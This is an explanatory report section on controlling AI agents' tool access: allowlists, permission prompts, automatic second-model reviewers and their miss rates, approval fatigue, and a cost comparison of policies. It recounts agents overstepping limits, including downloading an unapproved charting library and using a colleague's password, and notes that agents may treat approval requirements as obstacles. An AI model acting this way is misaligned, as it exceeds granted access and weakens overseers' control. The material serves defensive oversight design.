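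Operators should also word limits as rules rather than as descriptions of what the agent can access. For tests of its models, Anthropic recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the agent turns out to have internet access after all, the second sentence gives it no rule against using it. An operator should likewise write "use only the tools on this list" instead of "these are the only tools available".

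### Methods in use

OpenAI uses an allowlist for websites when it runs Codex internally (OpenAI, 2026). The agent can connect to expected sites, can't connect to certain blocked ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. It can also run common harmless commands without asking. A user can approve an action once or for the whole session, but can't override the limits administrators set.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels of control in the company's coding agent:

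- Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run without approval.
- The agent can also edit files inside the project folder without approval, because developers can review and undo those changes.
- A second AI model reviews most other actions, including commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

Codex has a similar automatic reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The agent's restricted environment contained 9,280 of them, which needed no approval. With manual approval, the user would have been prompted about each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of these and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and asked the user about the other three.

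The reviewer is separate because developers train the working agent to finish tasks, which may lead it to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. Anthropic's reviewer also doesn't see the working agent's explanations, so they can't sway it. After three rejections in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user.

Automatic reviewers make mistakes. OpenAI's reviewer rejected about 90% of invented cases in which an agent went too far. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent.

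Agents also reach outside services through connectors, such as Model Context Protocol servers. An operator can keep a catalog of approved connectors and make the agent request any others. Codex can require approval for individual connector tools, and OpenAI lets the automatic reviewer handle those requests. OpenAI also logs which connectors its agents use. Logs like these would give an operator a good starting point for a catalog.

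A catalog shouldn't rely on developers' descriptions of their connectors, because no central authority checks those descriptions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an AI model sorted 120 tools by their descriptions into categories such as deleting or spending. In simulated bans on each category, the system allowed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. The test deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate for ordinary ones may be lower.

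### How carefully people read prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They may still be paying attention, since a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of requests if 2% were harmful. For comparison, OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99%.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while an automatic reviewer blocked 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

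This drop is good evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many. But fatigue explains only part of the problem, since testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early on. Developers working on their own projects may be more careful than the testers, who had nothing to lose. Anthropic also published the result to support making automatic review the default.

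People without a software background did better in the study of user-authored policies, although that study used a different task. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assignment. One group decided whether to allow each action. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

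| Who decided | What they had to stop | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | Clearly dangerous commands | 13.6% |
| Anthropic's automatic reviewer | The same commands | 89% |
| Participants who decided on every action | Actions outside the assistant's task | 60% |
| Participants who set rules first | The same actions | 40% |

The participants who set rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18 but stopped fewer unwanted actions. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, but the study can't show this. The study's prompts described each action in plain language, which may be one reason both groups did better than Anthropic's testers.

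Developers' own accounts also suggest that they tire of permission requests. Of the 107 people who answered the permission questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% reported reading requests carefully, 20.6% reported approving them by default, and 33.6% reported becoming less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Some users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost anything. Automatic approval of this kind contributed to 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

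An operator therefore shouldn't treat repeated approval as evidence of what a user wants. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" buttons reduce fatigue but silently widen what an agent may do. An operator could instead ask users to approve a plan rather than every step. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, so they probably read plans more carefully, though some may reject a plan because they dislike the design rather than because it is dangerous.

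### Informing without blocking

Agent Detector, the program by Canale and Soulis, is designed to find agents that employees install themselves. It scans each computer every hour, and if it finds an unapproved agent, it informs the employee instead of blocking the agent. A window lists the AI tools it has detected, marks the ones the company has approved, and gives a link to the company's AI policy and a contact address. The employee has to tick a box before closing the window.

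The window returns after every scan that still finds the agent. According to the paper, clicking the button records the employee's acknowledgement but doesn't give them permission to keep using the agent.

Canale and Soulis chose not to block agents partly because companies already have other software that can block them. They also expect a block to push some employees to personal devices, and they think telling well-meaning employees about the policy is often the most effective control.

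An hourly scan will also usually miss an agent that keeps one connection open to certain AI services, because the detector can recognize those connections only for their first few minutes. The test conditions were more favorable because each scan ran within seconds of the agent's start. An acknowledgement record doesn't prove that anybody read the notice, since any program running under the employee's account could create such a record.

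Hourly notices can cause fatigue as well. An employee who keeps an unapproved agent for a 40-hour week could see 40 notices. Canale and Soulis recognize this problem and leave the best frequency to future studies. They also haven't tested whether the notice persuades anyone to stop using an agent.

Operators could apply the same idea to approved agents. At the end of each task, the software could list every program the agent installed and every service it contacted, and mark the unapproved ones. The employee with the sales charts would then at least learn about the mapping service. But the list can't undo a leak, so it suits only steps that are easy to reverse.

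### Comparing the policies

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent asks for a tool. A harmless tool is worth 10 to the operator, and 2% of the tools that agents request are harmful. A review costs 2 and catches 80% of the harmful ones. A ban stops most use, but 10% of it survives. If *H* is the damage from a harmful tool, the average value of each request is

- toleration: 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × *H*
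- review: 0.98 × 10 − 2 − 0.02 × 0.2 × *H*
- ban: 0.1 × (0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × *H*)

| Policy | If a harmful tool costs 400 | If a harmful tool costs 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Toleration | 9.8 − 8 = 1.8 | 9.8 − 80 = −70.2 |
| Review | 9.8 − 2 − 1.6 = 6.2 | 9.8 − 2 − 16 = −8.2 |
| Ban, with 10% of use surviving | 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18 | 0.1 × −70.2 = −7.02 |
| Fully enforced ban | 0 | 0 |

Review is clearly best at the lower damage, and a fully enforced ban is best at the higher one. Toleration is best if a harmful tool does less than 125 in damage, because review then costs more than the damage it prevents. Review beats a fully enforced ban up to a damage of 1,950 and the leaky ban up to 3,410.

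At a damage of 400, review is better than toleration only if it catches more than 25% of harmful tools. If it caught only 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, each request would be worth 0.9, half as much as with no review. If it caught 89%, each request would be worth 6.9. Both catch rates come from a test with dangerous commands, so they may not apply to reviewing tools.

A cheap automatic review can also make higher damage acceptable. At a damage of 4,000, an operator using a review that catches 89% and costs 2 loses 1.0 per request. If the same review costs 0.1, the operator gains 0.9 per request, which is slightly better than a fully enforced ban.

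At a damage of 4,000, the leaky ban becomes worse than the original review if more than about 12% of use continues despite the ban, instead of the assumed 10%. Technical blocking therefore matters most where the damage would be greatest.

Whether review is worthwhile also depends on the share of tools that are harmful. At a damage of 400, review stops being worthwhile if that share falls below about 0.6%. An operator can therefore do better than with a single policy by allowing low-risk tools such as text formatters without review, reviewing most others, and blocking those that could expose patient records or delete live databases.

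### Reviewers as a bottleneck

Agents can produce requests faster than people can judge them. At one minute each, the 720 requests in OpenAI's example would take a person 12 hours to review. Similarly, flawed training tasks at Anthropic accumulated faster than staff could filter or fix them. Reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

Automatic review removes most of this work. In OpenAI's example, it left only three questions for the user. An allowlist also reduces the work, because one review can serve many requests. If it serves 20, the amount subtracted for review falls from 2 to 0.1 per request, which raises the value in the example from 6.2 to 8.1 when the damage is 400. But if the reviewer approves a harmful tool by mistake, all 20 tasks use it.

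People still need to make the most important decisions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that automatic review does not guarantee security, and Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Allowlists that go stale

An allowlist describes tools as they were when somebody approved them. While writing their paper, Canale and Soulis found that their own detector's catalog had missed some of an AI provider's network addresses. The catalog also treated a folder as evidence of one product, although another product had started using it too.

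The best remedy is to give every entry an expiry date, along with the approved version, the data the tool may handle and the name of the person responsible for it. With 120 entries that each last a year, the operator has to review about ten a month. If nobody renews an entry, it drops off the list and the agent has to request the tool again the next time it needs it, so unused tools are removed without further work.

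Broad rules need a separate check because they can allow tools that nobody has reviewed. For example, a rule that lets an agent run any Python script covers every script the agent later writes or downloads. Claude Code ignores rules this broad in its automatic mode.

### Approving a tool without excusing how the agent got it

Suppose the agent has downloaded the charting library without permission, and a review finds the library safe and useful. If the operator simply adds it to the allowlist and accepts the charts, the agent's shortcut has worked, and this may teach agents to take more shortcuts.

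Approval alone doesn't change a deployed model, but the developer may later train on records of successful sessions, and a session that ended with good charts could count as one. Even without training, an automatic reviewer may mistake the approval for consent to similar steps, and employees may conclude that agents don't need to ask.

Refusing every tool that an agent took without permission isn't a good answer, because the company would lose useful tools. The 27 discovered systems described earlier included several that organizations kept because they worked well. The operator should instead make two separate decisions:

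| | The tool | The way the agent got it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is it safe and useful enough to allow from now on? | Did the agent have permission at the time? |
| Evidence | A review of the tool | The log of the agent's actions |
| Possible result | Allow, restrict or remove it | Record a violation, fix the instructions or limits, and keep the session out of the examples of good work |

If developers use the session in training, they should score it as a failure even though the charts were good, and base the score on the action log rather than on whether the agent admitted the download. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning shows how training can otherwise make a model less open without improving its behavior. An agent that downloads a tool without asking and reports it should score lower than one that asks first, but higher than one that doesn't report it.

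The colleague's password shows why the two decisions have to stay separate. The operator may agree that the agent needs the sales database and give it its own read-only account. But the colleague still has to change the password, and the agent's use of it remains a violation.
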